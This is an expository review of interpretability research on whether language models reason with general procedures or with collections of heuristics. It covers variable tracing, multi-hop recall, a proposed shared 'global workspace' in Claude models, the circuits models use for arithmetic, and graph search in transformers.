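For the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model learned to answer with the digit on line 1 or, sometimes, the digit on line 2. The line-1 heuristic often works because, in randomly generated programs, the digit at the root of a long chain tends to be near the top. But if c = 5 is the first line of the example above, the heuristic wrongly gives 5. Much later in training, accuracy jumped again and ended above 99.9% on programs the model had never seen.

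To find out how the final model worked, the researchers copied each program and changed the digit at the root of the chain, for example from 8 to 3. They ran the model on the copy and inserted its activity from one place into the same place in a run on the original program. If the answer changed to 3, that place had been carrying the digit. In the example, the digit would travel from the 8 to the "b" in "q = b" and then to the "q" in "z = q". This happened mostly in layers 6 to 9, and around layer 10 the model matched the result to the variable in the question. One attention head helped with both the second and the third link. We would expect this if the network repeats a single operation, but not if it has a separate rule for each depth.

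Digits and variable names were also in separate parts of the model's activity. The researchers' intervention succeeded 92% of the time when they swapped only the part for digits, and 87% of the time when they swapped only the part for variable names.

The line-1 heuristic persisted throughout training. When the answer was on line 1, the digit often went straight to the final token in the first layers, without passing through the chain. The tracing mechanism formed on top of this heuristic and overrode it when the answer was on another line. The line-2 heuristic mattered only early in training.

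This is the clearest case here of training producing a general mechanism, but the researchers designed the data to defeat shortcuts, and most text on the internet isn't designed that way. They also lost track of the signal partway along some four-link chains, and a 12-layer network that needs about one layer per link could not follow a hundred-link chain in one pass.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model trained on ordinary text, named the capital of the state containing Dallas by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin in one forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues found this route using a stand-in for the model that replaces its neurons with 30 million features, which are easier to interpret, and then tested it in the model itself. When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the features for Texas weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and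 the model named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something other than a capital.

The California activity that changed the answer to Sacramento came from a prompt about Oakland. The second step therefore worked with an input from a different prompt, as a general "find the capital" operation should. But when the researchers inserted activity for places that were not U.S. states, they sometimes had to use a stronger intervention to change the answer, so the operation may not be fully general.

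A table of cities and their states, followed by a table of fifty state capitals, would have passed the same test. Supporters of the small-programs view expect circuits to feed into one another, so they can accept the Dallas result. How freely the steps connect is a harder question for them. If a model needs a special link for each pair of circuits, it has a large collection of chains, but if any circuit can use any other circuit's result, the model has something closer to the shared store of a production system. The Dallas study can't settle this, partly because its method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

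### A shared workspace

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested whether larger Claude models have a shared store. They borrowed the idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialized brain processes run in parallel and that information becomes available to all of them when it enters a small common channel. They guessed that such a channel in a language model would hold concepts the model is ready to put into words.

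Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the fact that a small nudge to the activity at one layer changes the last layer's activity, both at the same token position and at later ones. For small nudges, a matrix called the Jacobian describes the change. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*), for all *t*′ ≥ *t*

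where *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activity at layer *l* and position *t*. Multiplying a layer's activity by *J*ₗ, and then applying the model's usual output step, gives a score for every token. The top tokens are the words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Without the averaging, the lens would mix up what a model could say in many contexts with what it is about to say in this one.

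The lens gives each token a direction in the model's activity. The J-space is the part of the activity that can be built from a few of these directions. Only about 25 directions are strongly active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activity. The J-space has readable content from about a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the output.

One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. (The same kind of swap changed the rhyme a model had planned for a couplet.)

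To check whether the spider direction simply contains a little of the answer, 8, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. In another test, they split the model's representation of each intermediate concept into a J-space part and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part redirected 61% of answers, while swapping the remainder redirected 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers also held the J-space fixed, so most of the remainder's effect had gone through the J-space.

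The lens also showed longer chains. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of France with that of China on four prompts. Claude then gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and yuan as the currency. The same edit changed all four answers, so all four computations seem to have used the same representation.

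The larger test in the full paper, which covered 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, gave more mixed results. The swap produced the right answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures came where the lens had detected little of the original concept. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in a way that the lens's single-token directions miss.

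Even so, a value that many later computations can read, and that a researcher can replace with another, behaves a lot like a variable. However, the lens can show only that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are all present, not how they are related, so we can't use it to determine whether the J-space distinguishes "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

### What the models could do without it

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language in the J-space. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

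An experiment on line lengths gave a similar result. A model continuing a passage with lines of about 46 characters broke its own lines in the right place, although the lens showed no numbers while it read. When asked how long the line was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the J-space. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. The model uses the same information in both tasks but processes it differently.

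The researchers then removed the contents of the J-space by deleting the ten strongest directions at every position, over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Even with the widest band, Sonnet 4.5 was about as good as before at multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment, picking the odd one out, and finding answers in a given text. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and it dropped well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 in translation, summarizing, analogies, sonnets and trivia questions.

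The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers attribute this to the written steps, which store intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to store.

The researchers say that flexible reasoning uses the J-space and automatic processing doesn't, but the boundary between the two is unclear. They count recalling a single fact as automatic, yet performance on trivia suffered badly when the J-space was disrupted, and they cannot predict which tasks will need it. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could be a working definition of "automatic". The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space would then be true by definition, and no experiment could refute it.

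The split fits a mixture of the two views better than either view alone, one in which many specialized circuits do most of the processing and a small shared channel connects them when a task requires a new combination. If a model were only a bag of heuristics, each with its own triggers, there would be no obvious reason for circuits with unrelated jobs to share a format for intermediate results. But a pure deductive reasoner would use one stock of facts wherever they mattered, so it would not call a passage French and then continue it in Spanish. According to the LessWrong posts on heuristics and shallow circuits, circuits can be combined. The J-space may be part of how that happens.

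### When a set of rules counts as a procedure

The two views differ only if "heuristic" is used in the narrower sense. In the broad sense, a defender of the heuristics view can correctly reply that these procedures are themselves made of heuristics. Each attention head in Wu and colleagues' network does something simple, and one of the network's working parts is the crude rule about line 1.

A large enough set of fallible rules will give the same answers as a general procedure on any finite test, so test scores alone can't show which one a model uses. The two should differ on inputs unlike those in training. The rules will have gaps wherever the training data did, while a procedure should handle new symbols and greater lengths until the model runs out of layers or starts to make slips. The trained transformers in Smolensky and colleagues' experiment did badly on this kind of test. The representations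 that McCoy and colleagues studied did well, since a word could take a role it never had in the data used to fit the formula.

Damage should also have different effects under the two views. Removing one rule out of thousands should cause failures on a small set of problems, whereas removing a part that a procedure uses for every problem should cause failures on all of them. Deleting the J-space doesn't quite test this, because the researchers deleted different contents at each position. They removed the data that a procedure would work on and left the parts that would carry it out intact.

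They came closer when they switched off the 1% of attention heads in the J-space's layers that best relay its contents from one position to another. The model's success rate at naming a concept they had planted in its activity fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. Switching off the selected heads changed the model's top choice for the next token at only 5% of positions in ordinary text. This suggests that the model has shared machinery for moving concepts between positions, which a general procedure would need, but it doesn't show that the model draws conclusions from those concepts.

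Outsiders can rarely check what was in a commercial model's training data, so it is hard to know which problems are new to the model. Adding large numbers avoids this difficulty, because there are about 80 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of their sums.

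## Arithmetic: one method or many rules of thumb

Addition is also a useful test case because everyone knows a general procedure for it, the method children learn at school. Several groups have traced how models add within a single forward pass, so we can compare their findings with that method.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths to complete "36+59=". One path estimates the size of the sum, going from a feature for adding something near 57, through one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, to one for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit, going from a feature for numbers ending in 9, through one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, to one for sums ending in 5. The paths then join, and the model answers 95.

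The estimate of 92 is off by 3, but it still leads to the right answer because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The next closest is 85, which is 7 away. When the last digit is right, any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is close enough.

| | Column addition | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5 |
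| Carry | carry the 1 | no carry |
| Tens digit | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so write 9 | the sum is near 92 and ends in 5, so it is 95 |
| Order | last digit first, then the tens | both paths at once |

Column addition and the model's method both rely on a memorized fact about 6 and 9. To get the tens digit, column addition carries the 1, while the model estimates the sum. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it nevertheless described carrying the 1. Column addition works for numbers of any length, but the model's estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum however large the numbers are. For two ten-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be accurate to better than one part in a billion, so a model with only these two paths could not add such numbers in one pass.

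The narrow feature for 6 and 9 doesn't show that the model uses rules of thumb, because a network that added by columns would probably need such features too. A simple neuron adds up its inputs and switches on if the total is high enough. Suppose one switches on for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, whose sums end in 5. The same four inputs also make up 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, so at least one of these pairs must also give the neuron a high enough total, and it will switch on for a sum that doesn't end in 5. A network of such neurons therefore has to detect narrower cases first and then combine them.

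The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, and the year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the model can get the publication year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model thus reuses one component for the same sum in different kinds of text, as a general procedure would.

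### Neurons that respond to patterns

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for rules of thumb. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They used only numbers that each model treats as a single token, so the model produced the whole answer in one forward pass.

To find the parts that mattered, the researchers ran a model on a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the activity of one part with its activity on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted a part as important if the swap made 158 less likely or 38 more likely. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last token, where neurons in the middle and late layers produced the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside this circuit of heads and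 neurons with its average, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, measured by how highly the model scored the correct answer.

They then tested single neurons in the same way. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to get the answers right. Most of these neurons responded to patterns a person could recognize. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, when a number contained a certain pattern of digits, or when the two numbers were equal. A program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such pattern.

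Many such neurons can settle on an exact answer although none of them computes it. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron supports every answer from 150 to 180 and another every answer from 140 to 165. A third supports even numbers, and a fourth supports numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158 gets support from all four. (This is a made-up set of neurons, but the patterns are of the kinds the researchers found.)

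Removing all the neurons for one type of pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit the pattern from 95% to an average of 66%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The researchers also removed neurons whose patterns fit a particular problem. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they tested.

We would expect roughly this kind of damage if the model used a bag of heuristics, since each rule matters for its own problems. But a column adder also has parts that matter only for some problems. If it lost the fact that 6 + 9 = 15, it would fail on 36 + 59 and still get 31 + 52 right. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a single compact mechanism used for every problem than against a general procedure made of many specialized parts.

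Two further findings are harder to fit with a textbook procedure. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important for that operation only. And on average, more neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than those it got right, so gaps in the set of rules don't explain its mistakes. In total, though, the neurons matching the failed problems gave the correct answer slightly less support. A system that adds up weak evidence would fail in this way, whereas a correctly executed procedure would not depend on how strongly its parts supported the answer.

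The researchers also checked whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. In Pythia-6.9B, they found no such mechanism between the first checkpoint with good arithmetic and the end of training. The heuristics built up gradually, unlike the variable-tracing mechanism in Wu and colleagues' small network, which appeared suddenly.

### Adding by rotation

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described what looks much more like one method. They studied nearly the same models as the earlier study, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right, respectively.

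They found that the models represent a number *a* approximately as a combination of these values:

*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A cosine and a sine give a position on a circle, so each value of *T* acts like a clock whose hand goes round once every *T* numbers. The value *a* adds a straight line, and a circle stretched along a line is a helix. To add two numbers, the model would set each hand to the sum of the two numbers' angles. For 36 + 59, the hands would move as follows.

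| *T* | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Final position | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | last two digits are 95 |

The last clock alone gives the answer if it is accurate enough. But neighboring sums are only 3.6 degrees apart on that clock, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. On the clock for *T* = 2 they are 180 degrees apart, which makes it easy to rule out even numbers such as 94 and 96. Using the clocks together resembles the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a rough size and an exact last digit also correct each other.

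Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the account most closely in GPT-J. They fitted the formula to the model's activity for a number, then replaced the real activity with the fitted version. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activity. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. Blocks of neurons in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. When the researchers also fitted such waves to the inputs of the most important neurons, the model kept about 75% of the accuracy it had with the real inputs.

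The weak point is the rotation itself. Turning one angle by another requires multiplying cosines and sines:

cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

The researchers saw the helices for the two numbers go in and the helix for their sum come out, but could not isolate a step that does this multiplication. They say rotation could be "one method of an ensemble". The helix for the sum also explained less of the behavior of Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models.

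The two accounts are closer than their titles suggest. A neuron that is active for every even result is both one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics and a reading of Kantamneni and Tegmark's clock for *T* = 2. The accounts differ on whether such neurons are separate rules that happen to add support for the same answer, or parts of one mechanism that can only be understood together.

### One adder for months, hours and numbers

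Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found evidence of a shared mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked questions such as "what month is six months after August?", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, as in ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to February. The researchers had expected it to move around a circle of twelve months, because it represents months in a circle.

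They showed this by moving the sum between tasks. When they inserted the internal result for 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted the result for six months after August into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes answered 114, perhaps because it doesn't represent hundreds when it works with months. Results for month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to March, so the model had not yet converted the sum into a month.

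The method even worked on questions the model got wrong. The model might name the wrong month when asked which month comes twenty months after October, but for questions of this kind the inserted result revealed a correct sum (here 30) in 63% of trials. The model's mistakes often came from converting the sum to a month, not from the addition.

The researchers traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off the rest of the layer instead lowered accuracy only to 86%, and most of the additional errors occurred when both numbers were large.

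The neurons form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which match the clocks. Each neuron in a group contributes an arrow, and the arrows add up to one that points to the answer's position on that clock, though a single arrow may point somewhere quite different. This dependence on the group is the best evidence that the neurons are parts of one mechanism, because a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense supports plausible answers on its own.

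The model also uses the same small set of neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, so most problems do pass through a shared part. But the study covers one model and mostly small sums. The researchers also had to make their direct adjustments to the clocks ten times stronger than the model's normal activity to change its answers, so the later layers may use more than the clocks.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

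In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether a model uses the same neurons when a problem changes form. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. Accuracy varied widely by form. On multiplication, Llama 3 8B got 97% right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems.

For each form, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by importance and kept only those that ranked highly in all three forms. For addition and subtraction, between 100 and 500 shared neurons per layer were enough to preserve nearly all of the performance. Performance fell rapidly when the researchers switched off the shared neurons, but changed little when they switched off the same number of random neurons.

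The researchers then took problems that a model solved in one form but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from using a different circuit for each form.

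The overlap between the circuits supports this conclusion better than the copying does. The copied neurons are among those that write the answer, and their activity came from a successful run with the same answer. Copying it might therefore supply the finished answer without repairing any calculation. The neurons' roles also varied more across the three forms than the set of neurons did. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons (53.9% for addition) fell into exactly the same types of pattern in all three forms, although the types overlapped considerably.

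Even so, the study weakens one common argument for the small-programs view, which is that a model retrieves different programs for the two prompts when it gets a problem right in code and wrong in words. In these models, the later part of the computation seems to be largely the same for both prompts, and the error may come from the input to that part.

### What happens to the carry

Most of these experiments used numbers that fit in one token, so the model had no separate digits to line up in columns. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

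In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a harder task that can be done column by column. Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the sum one digit at a time from left to right. This is the reverse of the order taught in school, so the model has to compute the carry into each column before it writes any digits to the right of that column.

Take 123 + 392 + 136. The columns add up to 5, 14 and 11. Wen and colleagues define a "carry potential" for each column, which is the value of everything to its right, measured in units of that column. For the hundreds column it is

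14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1, and 5 + 1 = 6, the correct first digit of 651. The researchers could read both the column's own sum and this continuous carry potential from the model's activity as it writes each digit.

On their account, the model's estimate of the carry potential is slightly noisy, and the model makes a mistake when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. An error of 0.03 makes no difference when the true value is 1.51, but when the true value is 0.98 it turns a carry of 0 into a carry of 1, and the digit comes out one too high. The model's errors were indeed mostly off by one and concentrated where the true value was near a whole number.

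An imprecise general procedure would produce this pattern. The school method also uses the sum of each column and the carry, but here the carry starts as an estimate. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rough path could also be estimating the carry, since 36 + 59 can only be near 92 if the tens column receives one. However, Wen and colleagues looked mainly at the last layer, where the computation is nearly over. Reading a quantity from a model's activity also doesn't prove that the model used it.

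*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) used interventions on neurons to study simpler problems, addition and subtraction, and identified distinct circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits that operate independently of one another. If they are fully independent, the tens circuit can't receive a carry from the units circuit and must get that information some other way, for example from an estimate of size.

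Networks can learn to represent a carry explicitly. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer trained on multiplication did so when the format put a space before each digit of the answer, and it stored the incoming carry there. The researchers see no conflict with the evidence for heuristics in large models, "whose data never forced a systematic carry". Their result fits the argument that general procedures develop where the training data make shortcuts fail.

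### Comparing centimeters with meters

The general procedure for deciding whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m is to convert both to the same unit and compare. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on questions like this about length and mass.

They express the correct rule with logarithms. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the numbers and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the sizes of their units, the first quantity is larger when

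(log *r*₁ − log *r*₂) + (log *s*₁ − log *s*₂) > 0

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the numbers is about 1.96, and the difference between those of the units is −2. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. The models were accurate when the total was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close.

A model that followed the correct rule a little imprecisely would also do worse on close cases. To tell the difference, the researchers compared how well the total above and two crude cues (which number is larger and which unit is larger) predicted how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other. The table shows what share of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences each predictor explained for metric lengths.

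| Predictor | All questions | Close questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Which number and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |
| All the heuristic cues tested | 88.6% | 68.7% |

The correct total barely varies on close questions, so one would expect it to predict little there. The 76.3% is striking because someone who knew only that 110 is more than 1.2 and that a meter is more than a centimeter could predict most of the model's preference, even though those two facts don't determine the answer. Both comparisons come out the same for 110 cm and 1.2 m as for 130 cm and 1.2 m, but the longer length is 1.2 m in the first pair and 130 cm in the second.

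The researchers also intervened on the model's activity, and could change its answers more reliably by altering the difference between the numbers and the difference between the units than by altering each quantity's size in a common unit. This is good evidence that the model doesn't convert first, but not that it uses heuristics, because adding the two exact differences is the correct rule. The case for heuristics depends on how well the crude cues predicted preferences, and those predictions were simple linear ones. None of the models wrote out a conversion before answering.

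Addition and comparison may differ here. A crude method usually gets comparisons right but sums wrong, so training is less likely to replace it for comparison.

### Good and bad mechanisms in the same model

A model may also contain a reliable mechanism and still give the wrong answer. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, could finish short lines of Python code with the right number of closing parentheses, from one to four. All seven managed one and two, but the GPT-2 models never got four right.

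The researchers measured how much each attention head and each neuron directly raised or lowered the scores of the possible answers. Most of the useful ones were accurate for only one number of parentheses, and many raised the scores of wrong answers along with the right one. But in CodeLlama-7b, a single attention head gave the right number almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%, so the rest of the network slightly reduced the model's accuracy.

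They then multiplied the output of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening ten heads raised accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. The method worked less well on arithmetic. Its largest gain was in Pythia-6.9B's multiplication, which rose from 14.4% to 34.7%. Llama 3 8B's addition rose only from 82.3% to 84.3%, and GPT-2 XL's addition stayed at 0%.

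Rai and colleagues call a mechanism "sound" if it was at least 70% accurate on two or more of the four tasks, which is not what logicians mean by the word. The test lines all followed one template in which only a number changed, so it is unclear whether even the best head would count ten parentheses correctly.

Still, GPT-2 XL would have seemed to have no method for four parentheses without the small adjustment that brought one out. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a procedure. A right answer is also weak evidence that it has one, since the answer may come from many unreliable parts that happen to agree.

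### An experiment that could decide it

Nearly all this evidence comes from small or older models. Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in 2024, is the only commercial model, and none of the experiments examined a model while it wrote a long chain of thought. The researchers chose simple tasks because their methods can handle them, and several experiments used only problems the models already got right. Larger models may have learned better methods or just have more and better rules.

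The tools also favor simple rules. Nikankin and colleagues defined their patterns by looking at neurons and noting what a person could recognize, and they acknowledge that this introduces a human bias. Even in a network that adds column by column, the neuron for 6 and 9 would look like a heuristic if studied alone. Researchers could measure this bias by building a network known to add by columns and counting how many of its neurons the same program labels as heuristics. If the share is close to 91%, the figure for Llama 3 8B is weak evidence about which method the model uses.

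A more direct experiment would extend Feucht and colleagues' swaps to long numbers. A current model would add pairs of ten-digit numbers without a chain of thought, writing one digit per forward pass. Researchers would first use only short problems to find the part of the model's activity that holds the carry, then record their predictions. Next, they would take a carry of 1 from one problem and insert it into a column of an unrelated problem where the carry should be 0.

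If the model has a general procedure, the digit should go up by exactly 1 (or from 9 to 0) for every pair of digits in every column, including columns further left than any in the short problems. If it has many heuristics instead, the swap should work for some pairs of digits and fail for others, with no pattern except how often similar sums appeared in training. If the model uses an estimate rather than a carry, the same experiment would have to swap the estimate.

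Wen and colleagues' account gives a way to allow for noise in the result. A noisy general procedure should make errors equally often on two columns with the same carry potential, even if the columns have no digits in common. If the error rate still depends on the digits, the model is relying on rules for particular digits.

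## Whether models search through possibilities before they answer

Column addition requires no choices, because each column determines what to do in the next. Someone proving a theorem or planning a route has several possible next steps, and often can't tell at first which will work. Explicit search tests several candidates and drops the failures. In amortized selection, the searching was done once, during training, and is reused whenever the model recognizes which response fits. A locksmith may start out trying keys one at a time and, after years of practice, pick the right one at a glance, at least for familiar kinds of lock.

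The phrase "search over programs" blurs the difference between selecting a program and searching for one. When Chollet compared a prompt to a search query, he meant that the prompt picks out a program, as a catalog number picks out a book. Training loosely counts as a search over programs, since it adjusts the weights until the network's computations give good predictions, but it ends before the model receives a question. A model searches over programs explicitly only if, while answering, it tries one method, checks the result and then tries another, as Chollet later claimed o3 does.

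### Following a route through a graph

Graphs make a good test because researchers can set exactly how far ahead a model has to look. A graph is a set of points joined by arrows. Suppose that the arrows, listed in scrambled order, form two routes out of S:

- S → K → R → D → G
- S → M → B → T → Z

The model has to name the first point on the route to G. K and M look alike from S, so the answer depends on arrows further along. If each arrow is read as an if-then rule with one condition, finding the route is the same problem as finding a proof.

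Wu and colleagues' network traced variables at a rate of about one step per layer. If a model likewise follows one arrow per layer, a single forward pass can't complete a route with more arrows than the model has layers.

A faster method gives every point a list of the points it can reach. At first K's list contains only R, and R's contains only D. The next layer adds R's list to K's, which then covers two arrows. The other lists grow in the same way, so the layer after that can add the list of D, the furthest point on K's list, and K's list then covers four. Ten such doublings cover 1,024 arrows. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a transformer with *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, can use this kind of doubling to look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead. That is 9 steps with six layers and 129 with ten.

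A model can get past this limit by writing out its steps. Each token gets its own forward pass, so the length of the text, rather than the number of layers, limits how many steps can build on one another. In the example, a model could start from G and write D, R, K and S, looking up one arrow per pass. In a graph with more branches and loops, it could write out a depth-first search, which follows one route until it gets stuck, goes back to the last point with an untried arrow, and continues from there. Ma and Sojoudi proved that two layers are enough for this if the network's vectors are long enough to record which points it has visited. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) gives similar constructions for other search strategies, again with a fixed number of layers and a record of the search so far in the input. According to *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning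 via Gradient Descent* (2025), even a one-layer model can find routes in a tree by writing out each step, although a tree requires less searching because it has only one route between any two points.

### What small networks learned

These constructions show what a transformer could do. To find out what transformers learn from training, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small ones on graphs of up to 41 points. Given a start and a goal, the network had to name, in a single pass, the next point on a route between them. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a network must search from the start to find the goal.

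The researchers trained one six-layer network on simple random graphs, in which long lookaheads are very rare. They trained two others on balanced graphs, which they designed so that every lookahead was equally common and rules of thumb didn't help. Each network trained on 883 million examples. The table shows how often they were right on new balanced graphs.

| Lookahead | Trained on simple random graphs | Trained on balanced graphs, lookahead up to 12 | Trained on balanced graphs, lookahead up to 20 |
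|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 26% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 40% | 100% | 99% |
| 14 | 51% | 96% | 99% |
| 16 | 50% | 67% | 99% |
| 20 | 49% | 49% | 97% |

(Long routes leave room for few branches, so a score near 50% in the lower rows is probably no better than guessing.)

The researchers then changed attention weights and parts of the input one at a time to see which changes mattered. In the network trained on lookaheads up to 20, they found the list-merging method in 92–99% of examples, depending on the lookahead, compared with at most 5% in an untrained network. The trained network therefore works out what all the points can reach at the same time, rather than trying one route after another and backing out of dead ends. Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition, since the network does test every candidate, but by brute force, much as forward chaining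 applies every rule. Under either definition, it is a general procedure that the network learned in training.

However, the networks often merged shorter lists than the longest ones available, because they had more layers than their training graphs required and training did not reward them for reaching further. Saparov and colleagues think this is why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 broke down at lookaheads just above 14.

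Training also became much less reliable as the graphs grew. The researchers trained 14 eight-layer networks for each graph size, each from a different random start, and almost none learned the task on the largest graphs. On graphs of up to 31 points, increasing the parameters from 0.9 million to 60 million did not clearly change how much training a network needed. The same happened when the researchers replaced arrows with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

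Writing out intermediate steps helped less than the theory might suggest. Models with three layers could learn to predict the next point in a depth-first search from a record of the search so far, at every graph size tested. But learning still got harder as the graphs grew, and adding parameters didn't make it easier.

### How far ahead large models look in one pass

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested much larger models on graphs like the S-to-G example, with between 2 and 10 equally long routes leading out of the start. They trained each model on routes of a single length and gave it only the correct first point to learn from. An eight-layer network with 1.6 million parameters learned routes of up to three steps, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5.4 (since replaced by newer models), but with its written reasoning switched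 off it reached five steps without examples in the prompt and seven with them. Reaching a length here only means doing better than guessing for at least one number of routes. Models trained instead to write the route out backward from the goal solved twenty-step problems after 20 training updates.

Working backward involves no choice on these graphs, because every point has only one arrow leading into it. The small network's attention patterns suggest that it worked backward. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how many steps a model can chain together in one pass than of whether it searches.

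The errors support the same conclusion. When Qwen 2.5-7B faced routes that were too long for it, 95% of its wrong answers were points on the correct route beyond the first one. It seems to have worked backward from the goal and run out of steps before reaching the start. A model that guessed from surface cues would also have chosen points on wrong routes.

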